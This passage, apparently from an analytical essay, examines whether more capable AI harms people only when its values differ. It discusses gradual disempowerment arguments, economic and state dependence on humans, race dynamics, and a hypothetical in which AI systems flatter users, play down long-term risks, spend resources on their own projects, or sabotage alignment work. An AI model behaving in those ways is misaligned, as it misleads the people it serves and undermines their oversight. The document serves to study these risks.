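If capability means success at one's own goals, the planner's new power did not make her more capable, because her goal was the valley's welfare and she became worse at achieving it. More generally, if an agent ranks outcomes exactly as we do, then getting better at achieving its goals on average means producing better outcomes for us on average, so the only-if claim is close to true by definition. It could still fail in a particular situation, because an agent that improves at most tasks may get worse at one. Developers can also increase a system's power without improving its judgement. For example, a company can give a system the passwords to a power station in an afternoon, whether or not its judgement has improved.

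### Institutions that stop needing people

People might also lose influence without anyone misusing an AI system or making an obvious mistake. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls this the "Phase 2" problem, the one that remains after people solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Someone can buy a coffee because growers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. If AI systems did most jobs better and more cheaply, wages would largely disappear and firms would have less reason to make what people want.

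States similarly depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments funded by oil revenue can already be less responsive to their citizens, and the same might be true of governments funded by taxes from AI companies. Culture also depends on people, but this is a weaker safeguard. Ideologies that ruined all their believers used to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideologies without human believers.

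Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to repair another only shifts the burden. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for instance, citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Competition makes it hard to opt out, since a firm that insists on human oversight may lose customers to a faster rival, and a country that does so may fall behind its enemies.

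How bad this would be depends on what it is compared with. If the economy grew tenfold while people's share of it fell from all of it to a fifth, they would be twice as rich as before but have far less say in what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and count it as an enormous loss of potential. If people's share fell to a hundredth, they would have a tenth of what they had before. That would be closer to absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to get food and land because AI systems can outbid them.

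Kulveit and colleagues say that this drift can happen even while each AI system successfully follows its local instructions, which makes it a candidate counterexample. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes how likely this is. People who lose their wages may still own shares and land. If AI systems cannot own property, all the income from their work goes to human owners, and if they can, governments could tax that income heavily. Since most people own little, this could leave a small elite with nearly everything, but the elite would still be human. The leaders of a few countries and companies could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and would have strong reason to listen. The essay's rough guess is that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite technical alignment are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe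 from misaligned AI.

If that is right, most of the danger resembles the case of the ruler and his obedient police. The competitive pressure to let AI systems decide also looks weaker if alignment works. A company whose managers approve every decision will lose to one that lets AI systems decide, but the managers could instead have an AI system compete as hard as it can on their behalf and later ask them how to spend the proceeds.

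However, alignment work might slow a company down. Suppose a careful company's lead over a reckless one is equally likely to be anything from minus three months to plus three. If the careful company stops for a month to work on alignment, its chance of finishing first falls from a half to a third. If the work succeeds only half the time, the chance that an aligned system finishes first is one in six. But when the reckless company wins, the harm comes from an AI system with the wrong values, which is consistent with the only-if claim.

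Whether aligned systems would prevent gradual disempowerment also depends on what they are aligned with. An AI system that does whatever a company's board approves of will replace the staff if that raises profits. One that cared about what everybody would want after careful thought would look for another way. Defenders of the argument point out that institutions build and deploy AI more than individuals do, and that institutions serve people less reliably than they seem to. If AI lets a profit-seeking company do without workers who could strike and customers who have wages, the company is an agent with non-human values that has gained control, which makes this an example of the harm claim rather than an exception to the only-if claim.

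*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also presents the strongest case it can for the opposing view. It describes a scenario with about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries, in which people choose systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People gradually come to accept AI systems spending resources on their own projects. No system seizes power, but none is fully aligned with its users' interests. The essay argues that such half-aligned systems probably would not last, because people would set millions of them to work on improving alignment, and the systems would either be aligned enough to make progress or misaligned enough to sabotage the work. It acknowledges that the middle state could persist if people stopped wanting the truth.

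The essay also objects to treating every loss of human control as a harm. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might make better decisions for them than they would make themselves. Many people want to run their own lives even if they do it badly, so an AI that fully shared their values would leave some decisions to them.

### What is left of the only-if claim

The original only-if claim attributes the harm to the values of the agent that became more capable. If that agent only has to share its principal's values, the fishing boats and the bank clerk are counterexamples. In both cases, though, someone else who affected the result wanted something different. The harm in the planner's valley did not depend on such a difference, because it came from the planner gaining power faster than judgement.

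A more capable agent makes outcomes worse on average, by a given human ranking, only if at least one of three conditions holds: someone whose choices affect the outcome does not share that ranking, agents who do share it fail to coordinate, or an agent gains control while overestimating how well it can predict the consequences of its actions. People disagree about nearly everything short of catastrophe, so the first condition is almost always met. A powerful AI system that shares its owner's values may therefore still make outcomes worse for other people.
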